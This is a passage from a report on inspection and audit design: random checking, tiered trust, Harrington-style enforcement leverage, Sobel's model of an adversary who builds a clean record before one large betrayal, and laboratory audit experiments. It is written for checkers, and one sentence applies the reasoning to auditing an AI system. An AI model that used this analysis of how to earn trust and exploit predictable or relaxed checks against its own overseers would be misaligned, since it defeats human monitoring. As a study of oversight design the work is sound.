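Deterring both the manager and the clerk takes monthly inspection probabilities of 50% and 17%, or two thirds of an inspection per month in total. Suppose their employer can carry out only half an inspection per month on average, and an outside fraudster will work through whichever of the two offers the larger expected gain. For simplicity, every check succeeds.

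| Chance of checking the manager | Chance of checking the clerk | Fraudster's expected gain through the manager | Fraudster's expected gain through the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 37.5% | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| 25% | 25% | 5 | −1 |
| 50% | 0% | 0 | 2 |
| 43.75% | 6.25% | 1.25 | 1.25 |

In the first row, the employer trusts the manager and mostly checks the clerk. The fraudster works through the manager and expects to gain 7.5. Uniform checking reduces this to 5, but the employer still checks the clerk more than deterrence requires. If the employer checks only the manager, the fraudster works through the clerk and expects to gain 2.

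The fraudster's best option is worth least when both options are worth the same. If *p* is the chance of checking the manager, that means

10 − 20*p* = 2 − 12(0.5 − *p*),

which gives a *p* of 0.4375 and leaves 0.0625 for the clerk. The employer could put sixteen tickets in a hat each month, seven for the manager, one for the clerk and eight blank. The fraudster can know all this and still expect no more than 1.25.

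The manager gets seven times as many checks as the clerk, without any assumption about which of them is more honest. The square-root rule would instead divide the checks according to how suspect each person is, so the clerk would get more if the clerk were more suspect.

### Announcing the odds

At these rates, the fraudster expects to gain the same through either person, but the expected damage to the employer is about 5.6 through the manager and 1.9 through the clerk. The employer can steer the fraudster to the clerk by announcing that it will check the manager 45% of the time and the clerk 5%. The fraudster then expects to gain 1 through the manager and 1.4 through the clerk, so chooses the clerk, and expected damage is 1.9.

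Inspector leadership means gaining an advantage by announcing a random strategy and committing to it. The commitment matters as much as the announcement. Suppose an inspector instead decides each month whether checking the manager is worthwhile. A check costs 1, and catching a violation is worth 5. The inspector has no reason to check a manager who never cheats, but a manager who is never checked has every reason to cheat. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random. The inspector checks half the time, and the manager cheats 20% of the time, the rate at which the expected value of a check equals its cost.

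*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains that in this equilibrium, how often the manager cheats or the inspector checks depends only on the other side's payoffs. Doubling the manager's penalty to 20 therefore leaves the rate of cheating at 20%, while the inspector cuts checks from 50% to 33%. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of an auditor checking an AI system's work.

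An inspector who can commit to checking slightly more than half the time, whatever the checks turn up, avoids the paradox. The manager no longer gains by cheating, so the cheating stops. The inspector must then keep paying for checks that find nothing, which a budget committee may well see as waste. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) imagines a roulette wheel with verifiable odds that determines whether to inspect, which would remove the inspector's temptation to skip a check.

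Maschler's version gives only the inspector this advantage, because the other party has promised to obey the rules and so can't openly threaten to break them. Safeguards inspectors are in a similar position when they notify a state of their procedures in advance. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) conclude in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that, under reasonable assumptions, the state will then comply.

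### Spreading inspections over time

The treaty inspector's equal draw between January, February and March has a weakness if the opponent can see the visit happen, because the opponent can wait for the visit and then violate. Two times in three, the visit comes in January or February and leaves at least one month in which a violation is safe. If no visit has come by March, the opponent knows that one is coming and complies.

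The inspector does better by visiting in March more often, with odds of 25% for January, 25% for February and 50% for March. Suppose a successful violation is worth 1 to the violator and getting caught is worth −1. Waiting for the visit before violating succeeds half the time, so it is worth 0.5 on average, down from 0.67 under the equal draw. Violating in January succeeds three times in four and fails once in four, so it is also worth 0.5 on average.

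von Stengel finds such odds by working backwards. The method is called recursive because each month begins a smaller version of the same game, with fewer months left and perhaps fewer inspections. With one inspection and *n* months left, the inspector should use it now with probability

1/(*n* + *b*),

where *b* is the penalty divided by the gain from a successful violation. In the final month the inspector uses it for certain. With *b* at 1, the chances are one in four in January and, if the inspector hasn't yet visited, one in three in February. If getting caught ends the game but carries no further penalty, *b* is zero and the equal draw is best after all.

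These odds don't depend on how many violations the opponent plans or whether one has already succeeded, as long as penalties are proportional to gains. An inspector rarely knows either. Von Stengel's example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the last may be worth most because it completes a bomb.

If the inspector announces these odds and commits to them, the opponent obeys the rules while an inspection remains. Suppose a caught violation does half as much harm as an undetected one. Announcing the odds then cuts the inspector's expected loss in the three-month game from 0.8 to 0.5. The remaining loss comes from the months after the visit, when the opponent knows no more inspections are coming. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could avoid this safe period by instead fixing the overall frequency of inspections and using a public lottery.

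An inspector should sometimes use inspections early instead of holding them back. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis consider a polluter who each day either dumps a truckload of toxic waste in a river or pays for legal disposal, and who carries on after getting caught. If legal disposal costs half as much as getting caught, an inspector with one visit to make in 20 days should make it on the first day with probability 50%. If the visit is still unused, the probability is again 50% on the second day, and so on, so the inspector will probably have used it within a week. The polluter has another load to get rid of every day, and a visit on the last day can't catch more dumping than a visit on the first.

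The value of unpredictability also varies. Avenhaus and Krieger study stores of spent nuclear fuel, where inspectors can visit at the end of each of the first three quarters and a full inventory at the end of the year finds anything missing. Suppose there is one visit besides the inventory, and it never misses a theft. If the visit is always at mid-year, a theft at the start of the year or just after the visit stays hidden for six months. The best random plan uses the three dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which reduces the expected time to detection to five and a half months. The gain is only two weeks because a mid-year visit doesn't leave a long gap. A visit always at the end of the first quarter would leave a gap of nine months.

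They also calculate how many seals inspectors must check on each visit. In a store with 100 sealed casks, inspectors can keep the expected time to detection at six months by checking 84 seals on one visit, 50 on each of two visits or 46 on each of three. The single visit needs the fewest checks in total, but it takes seven hours at the casks, and inspectors may have only two or three hours for seals on a one-day visit.

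### When to keep the rates secret

In all these games the inspector keeps the result of the draw secret, but whether to reveal the rates depends on what the opponent would otherwise believe. If the manager thinks the chance of detection is 20% when it is actually 55%, announcing the true rate prevents a violation, but if the two figures are swapped, the inspector should not announce it.

A bluff about how often checks happen works only until someone tests it, like the airport profile that Chakrabarti and Strauss criticised. Employees who share their experiences will eventually work out roughly how often they are checked. An inspector who expects this should choose rates that would still work if everyone knew them.

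Secrecy also helps when the aim is to catch offenders. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), which concerns fare inspections on public transport, notes that passengers can avoid uniformed inspectors more easily than those in plain clothes. Plain-clothes inspectors may therefore catch more fare dodgers but deter fewer.

Announcing the chance of a check can also let a small budget deter more people. Imagine 100 clerks who each gain 2 units if they cheat undetected and lose 10 if caught, and a budget of ten checks a month. Uniform checking gives everyone a 10% chance of a check, which is below the 17% threshold and deters nobody. The employer could instead choose 60 clerks by lot, tell them that each now has a one in six chance of a check, and leave the other 40 alone. The same ten checks are then just enough to deter the 60.

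Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, applies similar reasoning to school exams. He concludes that when learning takes pupils a lot of effort, schools should announce exactly what the exam will cover, because incentives spread over the whole subject may be too weak to motivate them.

So unequal checks can be better than equal ones even when the inspector trusts everyone to the same degree. But this works only if wrongdoing can't shift from people who are checked to people who aren't. An outside fraudster who learned the names of the 40 unchecked clerks would go straight to one of them.

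### When only some wrongdoers adapt

Most groups contain people who would never cheat, people who cheat clumsily and perhaps a few who study the checks first. Prior trust is still useful against the clumsy ones. In the earlier example with 1,000 parties, inspectors checked all 100 untrusted parties and 11% of the 900 trusted ones, while the uniform scheme checked 20% of everyone. If a share *m* of the wrongdoers adapt and move into the trusted tier, and 80% of the others stay in the untrusted group, that group contains 0.8(1 − *m*) of all wrongdoers. By the break-even rule, tiering catches more wrongdoers than uniform checking as long as this share is above 10%, which holds until 87.5% of the wrongdoers have moved.

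Counting the wrongdoers treats them all as equally harmful. Someone who takes the trouble to study the checks and earn trust probably has something bigger in mind. If each adaptive wrongdoer does *H* times as much harm as an ordinary one, the untrusted group's share of the total harm is

0.8(1 − *m*) / (1 − *m* + *Hm*).

Setting this equal to 10% gives a break-even *m* of 7/(7 + *H*).

| Harm done by an adaptive wrongdoer, relative to an ordinary one | Share of adaptive wrongdoers above which uniform checking prevents more harm |
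|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 50 | 12% |
| 100 | 6.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

If eight of ten wrongdoers do one unit of harm each, and the other two adapt to the checks and do 50 units each, tiering catches 6.8 of the ten on average and uniform checking catches two. But uniform checking prevents more harm, about 22 of the 108 units compared with about 18 for tiering.

An agency can't determine *H* or *m* from its records, and the answer is sensitive to both. One remedy is to reduce *H* by limiting what a trusted party can do without a second person's approval. If this cut *H* from 50 to 10, tiering would prevent more harm as long as fewer than 41% of the wrongdoers adapted.

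### Profiling that responds to the wrongdoers

The inspectors in that example never change their rates. *Passenger Profiling, Imperfect Screening, and Airport Security* (Persico and Todd, 2005) models airport screeners who do, and shows that profiling can persist even though passengers react to it. Screeners can tell two groups of passengers apart and try to maximize successful searches. Passengers commit a crime if the benefit outweighs the expected loss from getting caught, so crime in a group falls as screeners search it more.

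If searches of the first group succeed more often, screeners search that group more. Crime then falls in that group and rises in the other until searches of both are equally likely to succeed. Screeners may still search the first group much more, but the lighter checks on the second no longer leave an easy gap, because screeners would respond to any rise in crime there by searching it more.

Persico and Todd show that such profiling reduces crime in the targeted group but may raise or lower it overall. An example shows why. Each group has 1,000 people, and screeners make 400 searches, all of which detect any crime. Without searches, 100 people in the first group and 60 in the second would offend.

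Suppose each 100 searches deter 10 people in the first group and 20 in the second. If screeners ignore the groups and search 200 people in each, 80 offenders remain in the first and 20 in the second, a total of 100. If they instead pursue successful searches, they put all 400 into the first group, which leaves 60 offenders in each, a total of 120. Profiling raises the total because it moves searches away from the group that responds to them more. If the two groups' responses are swapped, profiling reduces the total from 100 to about 93.

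Persico and Todd conjecture that dropping the profiling system at real airports would increase crime. They cite American customs data in which directed searches were about six times as likely as random ones to find contraband. They think extra deterrence in groups with so little crime probably couldn't make up for the deterrence lost elsewhere. That seems plausible for ordinary smuggling. But a success rate measures how much crime there is in a group, and whether dropping profiling would increase crime depends on how much crime an additional search would deter in each group.

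The model also works only if screeners catch enough offenders to notice when crime moves from one group to another. Persico and Todd acknowledge that this may fail when screeners rarely catch anyone, and suggest that a central system could help by pooling information from many airports. Even then, there may be too few terrorism cases to learn from. Investing in better detection is safer in their model because it always reduces crime.

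They also let members of the heavily searched group pay someone in the other group to commit the crime for them. Doing so is worthwhile only if the lower chance of detection saves them more than the accomplice charges. This suggests a limit on the safe gap between two tiers' checking rates. For a wrongdoer with *v* and *F* both at 10, each percentage-point drop in the detection probability is worth 0.2 units. If getting into the trusted tier costs 3 units, the wrongdoer has no reason to move when the gap is less than 15 points.

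With 200 checks for the 1,000 parties, a gap of 15 points means checking 33.5% of the untrusted group and 18.5% of the trusted tier. If eight of the ten wrongdoers are in the untrusted group, this catches about three of them on average, compared with two under uniform checking and eight under the original tiers. The narrower gap loses most of the original tiers' advantage over uniform checking, but it removes wrongdoers' incentive to move into the trusted tier. It doesn't help against an employee who was honest when hired and became dishonest later, because that person is already in the trusted tier and doesn't need to move.

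## Theory of trust earned over time

In the inspection games above, a party's record mattered only when it gave the party more to lose. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington built an enforcement scheme around that exception to explain why many firms obey regulations even though inspectors seldom visit and fines are low. His explanation is also the strongest theoretical argument for lighter checks on trusted parties, because the prospect of earning them helps deter violations. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) makes the opposing argument that someone with hostile motives can earn trust through good behaviour and exploit it later.

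### Lighter checks as a reward

In Harrington's model, a regulator divides firms into two groups. Inspectors seldom visit the light group and fine violators there only a little. They visit the heavy group more often and fine violators more. A firm caught violating in the light group moves to the heavy group, and it has some chance of moving back if inspectors find it complying there.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the scheme in the laboratory, and their parameters make a good worked example. In each period, inspectors visit a firm in the light group with probability 20% and fine a violator 50 units. In the heavy group, the probability is 50% and the fine is 300. A firm that passes an inspection in the heavy group has a 90% chance of returning to the light group, so a complying firm has a 45%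 chance of returning each period. Complying costs 200 per period. The game has a 10% chance of ending after each period, so firms multiply the weight they give each successive period by 0.9.

In the heavy group the expected fine is 150, which is 50 less than the cost of complying. A firm that looked only one period ahead would violate. A firm that looks further ahead also has to consider what a place in the light group is worth. Take a firm that violates in the light group and complies in the heavy one, and call its expected total costs from now on *V*₁ if it starts in the light group and *V*₂ if it starts in the heavy one. Then

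*V*₁ = 10 + 0.9(0.2*V*₂ + 0.8*V*₁)

*V*₂ = 200 + 0.9(0.45*V*₁ + 0.55*V*₂).

The 10 is the expected fine in the light group. Solving the two equations gives 599.3 for *V*₁ and 876.6 for *V*₂, so being in the light group is worth about 277. Complying in the heavy group brings a 45% chance of moving to the light group next period, which is worth 0.9 × 0.45 × 277, or 112. Economists call this extra incentive enforcement leverage, and here it exceeds the 50 the firm would save by violating. A firm that always violated would never leave the heavy group, and its fines would come to 1,500 in the long run instead of 877.

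The leverage depends on firms having a realistic chance of returning to lighter checks. If a firm in the heavy group moves back only 10% of the time after passing an inspection, complying costs it 1,737 in the long run, and it does better to violate and pay the fines. When the chance is 90%, firms in the heavy group comply as long as complying costs less than about 352 a period, which is more than twice the expected fine. That limit falls to about 172 when the chance is 10%.

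### More compliance from the same inspections

With these parameters and the 90% chance of return, about 31 firms in every 100 are in the heavy group at any time. They comply, and the other 69 violate. Inspectors make about 29 visits per 100 firms. If they spread those visits evenly and imposed the maximum fine of 300 every time, the expected fine would be 88, and no firm would pay 200 to avoid it.

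The table compares this with some other ways to divide the visits, all with a maximum fine of 300.

| How inspectors divide their visits | Visits per 100 firms each period | Firms complying |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate for everyone | 29 | 0 |
| Harrington's two groups | 29 | 31 |
| 31 firms chosen by lot, each visited just over two thirds of the time | 21 | 31 |
| Two groups, with firms entering the heavy one by lot | 15 | 31 |
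| Same rate for everyone, just over two thirds | 67 | 100 |

The third row is the announced lottery from the previous section. It needs no records and still uses fewer visits than Harrington's scheme, so some of the scheme's advantage over uniform scrutiny comes from concentrating the visits. But Cason and Gangadharan chose their parameters to give participants clear incentives, and a regulator that wanted to save visits would choose different ones. Suppose inspectors visit 5% of the light group without fining anyone there, visit 26% of the heavy group, and always return a firm that passes to the light group. About 8 visits per 100 firms then keep 16 of them compliant, while a lottery would need about 11 visits.

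The fourth row follows a scheme that Lana Friesen published in 2003 and called optimal targeting. In this example, visits to the light group deter very little. They mainly determine which firms move to the heavy group, and a lottery can do that without any visits. Friesen's scheme therefore never inspects the light group. It moves firms out of that group at random, whatever they have done, and they have to earn their way back. It needs the fewest inspections of the two-group schemes in the table, but it leaves the whole trusted tier unchecked, and every firm in that tier knows that nobody will inspect it this period.

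Even in Harrington's own version, firms comply only in the heavy group. A firm that violates in the light group expects to lose about 60, with 10 from the expected fine and 50 from the risk of being moved to the heavy group, while complying would cost it 200. Lowering the cost of compliance also weakens the threat of being moved, because a firm that can comply cheaply loses less in the heavy group. Only firms whose compliance costs are no higher than the expected fine of 10 comply in both groups. The model therefore supports having a lighter tier, but not assuming that the firms in it are honest.

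Joseph Greenberg's earlier version for income tax, published in 1984, does more to keep people honest because it adds a third group for habitual offenders, from which nobody returns. Cason and Gangadharan point out that this can reduce violations dramatically, but that if inspectors sometimes mistake compliance for a violation, everyone eventually ends up in the third group. How soon that happens depends on what people do in the light group. Suppose that 1% of inspections give the wrong result, that the first two groups have the inspection rates above, and that every inspection in the second group moves a party either back to the first group or on to the third. A party that always complies would take about 50,000 periods on average to reach the third group, while one that violates in the light group and complies in the second would take about 700.

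The savings also depend on what the regulator knows. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, criticised Harrington for assuming that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. In the example, a firm whose costs are 375 never complies. Once caught, it stays in the heavy group for good and takes up half a visit every period.

High compliance and low fines also don't prove that leverage is at work. *Regulatory Dealing: Revisiting the Harrington Paradox* offers another explanation, that the US Environmental Protection Agency may tolerate violations in some places to get more compliance in others.

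### An enemy who behaves like a friend

In Sobel's model, someone has to decide whether to trust another person, such as an adviser, without knowing that person's motives. The adviser may be a friend who shares the decision-maker's interests or an enemy who wants the opposite, and only the adviser's conduct can show which. Some decisions matter more than others, and bad advice exposes an enemy. An enemy therefore has a reason to give good advice while little is at stake and to wait for an important decision before lying.

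A simple version shows when betrayal pays. Suppose trusted status brings a party *w* per period, for instance in salary or business. A betrayal brings *x* instead and ends the trust for good. If δ is the weight on the next period and *V* is the value of entering it still trusted, the party betrays when

*x* > *w* + δ*V*.

Let *w* be 2 and δ be 0.9. A party that expects never to have a worthwhile chance to betray values its standing at 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20, and would give it up only for more than that. Suppose instead that a chance to take 100 comes up in one period out of ten, and that otherwise the most a party could take is 1. *V* is then about 62 and the right-hand side is about 58, so an enemy in this position would turn down an unexpected chance to take 30, which the first party would accept. Someone waiting for a big opportunity can therefore have a cleaner record in small matters than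 an ordinary opportunist.

This limits what the checker can learn from good behaviour. Suppose one party in 100 is an enemy. If enemies always behave well when little is at stake, a party with 50 clean periods of low-stakes work still has a one in 100 chance of being an enemy. If enemies instead misbehaved in 20% of periods and the checker always noticed, ten clean periods would reduce that chance to about one in 1,000. A clean record is evidence of good motives only if an enemy would probably have spoiled it by then. The checker therefore learns more from the number of large opportunities someone has passed up than from their years of service.

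Later models follow the same sequence. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that in this literature trust-building usually comes first, followed by exploitation, which destroys the trust. In their own model, a spy with secret information leaves it unused for a while to seem ignorant, and the target becomes less careful. In Pei's *Trust and betrayals*, the patient player wants others' trust but gains by betraying it. In the equilibria that come close to its best result, it never follows a stationary strategy, so its past rate of good behaviour would be a poor forecast of what it will do next.

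A common precaution is to give newcomers small responsibilities and increase them gradually. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, studied this in a model where an adviser repeatedly informs a decision-maker who may secretly have different aims. A biased decision-maker who acts on those aims gets no more useful advice, so if more important decisions lie ahead, it has a reason to behave well now. Let *b* be the size of the bias, measured against the distance between the two situations that the adviser might report. In a two-period version, the biased decision-maker is indifferent between betraying now and later when

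stakes in the second period = 4*b*² × stakes in the first.

With a bias of 1, each decision should matter four times as much as the one before. Over ten periods the final decision then carries 75% of the total importance, and the decision-maker has no future left to protect when making it. In the paper's example, the chance that the decision-maker is biased and will act on it starts at 90% and is still 50% after nine periods of good behaviour. When the bias *b* is below 1/2, the stakes should shrink over time instead.

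In this model, the adviser accepts the 50% risk because it prefers to keep informing even a biased decision-maker. An organisation that fears one disastrous betrayal has different priorities, and gradual promotion is dangerous for it if the final responsibility is larger than anything the person still stands to lose.

### Small violations and one large one

Harrington and Sobel are consistent, because in both models good behaviour depends on the value of future standing. In the Harrington example, a detected violation in the light group costs a firm about 300, made up of the fine of 50 and a discounted loss of about 250 from moving to the heavy group. That matters a great deal to a firm that plans to operate for years and saves 200 each time it breaks a rule, but very little to one that could make 5,000 from a single violation, even if detection is certain. A firm that is about to close loses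 only the fine.

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) supports this with a model of a seller on an online marketplace who can lie about faulty phones, and whose public honesty score falls when buyers detect a lie. When every sale is worth the same and the score adjusts slowly, no strategy earns more than staying at one level of credibility, not even repeatedly building up the score and then exploiting it. Such cycles do earn more when demand is seasonal, because the seller can be honest in the quiet months and exploit its reputation when there is most to gain. This is close to what Sobel's enemy does.

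The prospect of closer scrutiny can work well against repeated small violations by parties who value their standing, but fail completely against a single large violation by someone who will no longer need that standing. A tiered programme can therefore have good compliance figures for years before a disaster. Real cases of betrayal after long service fit this pattern, although many of those people seem to have been honest at the start.

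### Capping what trusted parties can do

Limits on what a trusted party can do alone, suggested in the previous section, reduce the harm from a betrayal. By Sobel's reasoning, a low enough limit can also prevent the betrayal. If standing is worth 20 to a party and the checker always detects a betrayal, a party that can never take more than 10 has no reason to try.

The cap has to be lower when detection is less likely, so lighter checks require a lower cap. If the detection probability is *d*, a party that betrays loses 20*d* on average, so the most it can take must be below that. At 50% detection, the cap is 10. In the 1,000-party example, a trusted wrongdoer had an 11% chance of detection, so the cap would have to be 2.2.

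A cap on each transaction isn't enough if a trusted employee can approve twenty before anyone checks them. The limit should apply to the total that a trusted party could take before the next check is likely.

Caps lose their deterrent effect as the relationship nears its end. Suppose the cap is 10, a chance to take that much comes up in one period out of ten, and the checker always detects it. Working backwards from a known final period shows that the party stays honest while six or more periods remain and takes the chance if five or fewer do. Similarly, in *Le Bureau des Légendes*, a model of double agents who serve two rival intelligence agencies, the arrangement always collapses, partly because cooperation unravels as the end approaches. An organisation should therefore lower the caps or restore full checks before an employee leaves, ideally before the employee knows the date. It can't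 do this for a departure that only the employee knows about, so some checks have to continue throughout.

### How long a record should count

The two models have opposite implications for how soon to forgive a violation. In Harrington's model, firms in the heavy group comply because they can soon return to the light group, after about 2.2 periods on average if they keep complying. According to Cason and Gangadharan, Eric Helland found a comparably short penalty in the American pulp and paper industry, where regulators inspected mills more often for one or two quarters after catching them in violation. But losing trust is only a small penalty if a firm can easily regain it.

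How long a party should lose trusted status depends on what it could gain from a violation. If standing is worth 2 per period and detection is certain, losing it for two periods is enough to deter a violation worth 3. A violation worth 10 takes seven periods, and one worth 19 takes 29. If the violation is worth more than 20, no period is long enough, and the organisation has to rely on caps, other penalties or checks that stop the act in time. So it makes sense to forgive small violations fairly quickly and large ones slowly or never. A permanently excluded party has no standing left to lose, so from then on only checks and fines can deter it.

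Clean records need more caution, because checkers tend to overstate honesty when they miss violations. In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, the score counts every honest disclosure of a fault but only the lies that buyers detect. If the seller lies about a share *u* of the faulty phones and buyers detect a share *g* of the lies, the score settles at

(1 − *u*) / (1 − *u* + *gu*).

A seller who lies half the time gets a score of 67% if buyers detect half the lies, but 83% if they detect only a fifth, even though the seller behaves the same way in both cases. An inspector who used such a score to assign tiers would overrate the parties on lighter checks. Buyers who know the detection rate can correct for this, and the seller then gains nothing by managing its score. An inspector can make the same correction by giving less weight to clean periods with few checks.

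Giving more weight to recent conduct, as this score does, helps against parties who have changed since they earned their trust, but not against Sobel's enemy, whose recent conduct is as good as their earlier conduct. Against that enemy, a clean record can justify fewer checks on tasks like the ones the party has already done, but it gives little reason to relax checks when the party first gets the chance to do far more damage.

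## Laboratory experiments with auditors, managers and inspectors

The models so far assume that each side works out how the other will respond. Experimenters can test this by paying people to play a simplified audit or inspection. The experimenters see every violation, including those the checkers miss, whereas a real agency knows only about the ones it finds.

### Auditors who look where honest errors are

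The most direct test of whether lighter checks create a blind spot is an audit game in Bowlin (2011), *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk*. Some participants played auditors and others played managers. The auditors divided their resources among accounts that differed in their risk of honest error, which Bowlin calls non-strategic risk. The managers could override an account, meaning misstate it on purpose.

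The auditors put most of their effort into accounts with a high risk of honest error. The managers took advantage by overriding low-risk accounts more often than the others.

Falsification can reverse the risk ranking of two accounts. Suppose one has a 30% chance of honest error and the other has a 5% chance. If a manager never falsifies the first but falsifies the second 40% of the time, the second is wrong 43% of the time. It becomes the riskier account once the manager falsifies it more than about 26% of the time. An auditor who ranks the accounts by honest error alone would still give it the lighter check.

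Bowlin also asked some of the auditors to predict what managers expected them to do and how managers would respond. These auditors put more resources into the low-risk accounts. They had no new information about the managers, so the other auditors could have reasoned the same way but mostly didn't.

Bowlin's thesis, *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, adds that the prompted auditors used more resources in total and spent almost all of the increase on low-risk accounts, so they could protect those accounts without taking much from the high-risk ones. An inspector who already uses the whole budget can't do that, and would have to decide which high-risk checks to give up. A larger budget also led auditors to use more resources, but the prompt had a similar effect whether the budget was large or small.

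### Why risk ratings distract from motives

A follow-up experiment suggests that part of the problem is seeing different risk ratings side by side. In *Contrast Effects and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk of Fraud*, auditors divided resources among several accounts. When the accounts differed in their risk of honest error, the auditors used that difference as a rule of thumb and paid little attention to what managers stood to gain or lose from misreporting. They responded to these incentives when the accounts had the same risk of honest error.

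However, the auditors worked harder when managers faced large penalties for misreporting than when the penalties were modest. Game theory predicts the opposite, as in the earlier inspection game, where a heavier penalty allowed the inspector to check less often. Auditors who respond this way check managers least when the penalties are smallest, which is when managers need the most checking.

Any tiered programme labels some parties as riskier than others, which gives its checkers the kind of contrast that distracted these auditors. The labels may accurately reflect the risk of honest error and ordinary wrongdoing, yet still make checkers less likely to ask who would benefit from being in the trusted tier.

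People seem to treat risk differently when they know that someone intends it. In *Does Intent Modify Risk-Based Auditing?*, Kachelmeier, Majors and Williamson (2014) gave participants in an auditor's role risks of the same size, probability and consequences, but from different sources. When a risk had an unintentional source, participants spent more as it rose and less as it fell. When it came from another person's deliberate choices, they varied their spending less, and seemed to react more to the presence of a human threat than to its size.

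That looks irrational in the experiment, where the two kinds of risk were identical. But Kachelmeier and colleagues point out that real managers can commit more fraud wherever auditors think the risk is low. The participants' instinct made their effort closer to uniform across apparent risk levels, which is harder to exploit.

This seems to conflict with Bowlin's finding that auditors neglect strategic risk. The difference may be because Bowlin's auditors could go by an obvious difference in honest error, but had to work out for themselves where managers would cheat. If so, how an organisation describes a risk to its checkers could matter as much as the accuracy of its ratings.

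### What managers do when auditors are harder to predict

Chez Sealy of the University of Alabama and Chad Simon of Utah State University studied whether managers commit less fraud when they believe that auditors are thinking strategically, according to Utah State University's *New Study Finds Audit “Signals” Can Deter Fraud Before It Happens* (2025).

The University of Alabama's *Auditors Can Prevent Fraud Just by Tipping Their Hand* describes three levels of auditor reasoning. A zero-order auditor follows standard procedures and tries to finish efficiently. A first-order auditor considers how managers might manipulate the accounts. A second-order auditor also considers how managers might react to the audit plan, which is close to what Bowlin's prompt asked for. Managers who learned that their auditors used first- or second-order reasoning were less likely to commit fraud, because they thought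 they were more likely to be caught. Sealy suggests that managers find it scary not to know exactly what these auditors will do.

The managers who committed fraud anyway put more effort into hiding it, which made it harder to detect. Whether the signal helps overall depends on how much harder. Suppose ten managers would commit fraud without the signal and auditors would catch five of them. If the signal deters three, undetected frauds still fall as long as auditors catch more than two of the remaining seven (about 29%). But the managers who aren't deterred may also be the ones planning the largest frauds, and a count of cases doesn't measure their size.

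Sealy argues that the signal lets auditors deter fraud without spending much more. That may be true for a while, but managers who deal with the same auditors every year would eventually notice if the strategic thinking never changed what the auditors did.

In another experiment, Chen, Kelly and Salterio put 171 experienced managers, all graduates of business programmes, in a position much like that of a trusted tier. They asked the managers to imagine that their division was getting a less rigorous audit than the year before, then told them how the audits of other divisions were going and gave them a chance to manipulate their own division's reported income. The Smith School of Business' *Changes in Audit Attitudes Keep Managers Honest* summarises the results.

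Managers manipulated less when they heard that auditors elsewhere were collecting a different kind of evidence, such as outside confirmation of what managers had told them. Hearing only that auditors were checking a larger sample, or only that they had become more sceptical, did not reduce manipulation, but hearing both had an effect. A change of method made managers more cautious even when it was unlikely to detect more.

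Under the deterrence formula, a larger sample should deter managers if it raises the detection probability, and a new method that detects no more should make no difference. These managers seem to have responded more to surprise. That is a reason to vary the kind of check in a trusted tier as well as choosing at random whom to check. But the managers were responding to an imagined situation and had no job or money to lose. A new method may also lose its effect once managers learn that it rarely catches anyone.

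### Auditors who are themselves inspected

Regulators inspect auditors' work, which gives auditors a reason to put effort where the inspectors will look. *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* (2024) tested this with 182 experienced auditors, who planned the hours to spend on each account after learning whether regulators were likely to inspect a particular one.

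The auditors planned about seven more hours for trade receivables, the money that customers owe a company, when the inspection risk was high, although the risk of misstatement was the same. They took hours from accounts that inspectors were less likely to examine, even when those accounts had a high risk of misstatement. The American Accounting Association, in its summary of the study, suggests that regulators could make more inspections random so that auditors have less reason to guess what inspectors will review.

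The participants were professionals planning ordinary work, and the experiment didn't ask them to cheat. Parties can adapt to predictable checks without dishonest intent, by doing their best work where they expect it to be checked.

Bhaskar, in *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?*, studied how risk-based inspections affect the clients that inspectors seldom choose. The analysis covers 96 American undergraduates who played auditors for 20 rounds. In each round they had two clients, one with a 40% chance of a misstatement and the other with a 20% chance. They could spend up to six units of effort in total, and more effort gave them a better chance of spotting a misstatement.

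About half of the participants faced inspections. Each round had a 50% chance of an inspection, and 95% of inspections fell on the higher-risk client, so that client had a 47.5% chance of being inspected and the lower-risk client had a 2.5% chance. Participants who had put in too little effort paid a penalty, and the experimenter read out everyone's penalties at the end.

Bhaskar also measured how often participants approved a client's accounts after a warning that they were wrong. The warnings were 90% reliable. Rejecting the accounts cost 500 units of the game's currency, while approving them after a warning cost 2,700 on average.

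| Client | Inspections | Average effort | Warnings ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk | No | 2.57 | 10.3% |
| Higher-risk | Yes | 3.38 | 6.0% |
| Lower-risk | No | 2.41 | 8.8% |
| Lower-risk | Yes | 2.27 | 14.2% |

Inspections led participants to work harder on the higher-risk client. Their effort on the lower-risk client hardly changed, but they ignored more of the warnings about it. The statistical evidence for this increase is borderline in the main experiment but stronger in a preliminary version with 44 participants, where the rate rose from 2% to 19%.

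The calculations earlier in the report assume that the trusted tier loses out by getting less checking time. In Bhaskar's experiment, the lower-risk client got nearly the same effort as before and still fared worse. Bhaskar attributes this to the threat of inspection, which made participants anxious and drew their attention to the client that inspectors were likely to review. If that is right, tiering can weaken checks on the trusted tier even without reducing the time spent on them. The effect seems to need a tight budget, since an additional experiment with a limit of seven units suggested that it doesn't occur when auditors have more slack.

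A computer played the clients, so none of them was trying to exploit the auditors' inattention. A client who adapted to the auditors might have done more damage. Bhaskar is less sure than the American Accounting Association that random inspections would help. Auditors would find it harder to guess which work inspectors will see, but those who feel unable to manage the risk might become more anxious and make worse decisions.

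### Testing schemes that reward a clean record

Other experimenters tested whether the prospect of lighter checks encourages people to follow the rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator*, Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004) compared Harrington's two-group scheme, which moves violators to a closely inspected group, with Friesen's version and with random auditing.

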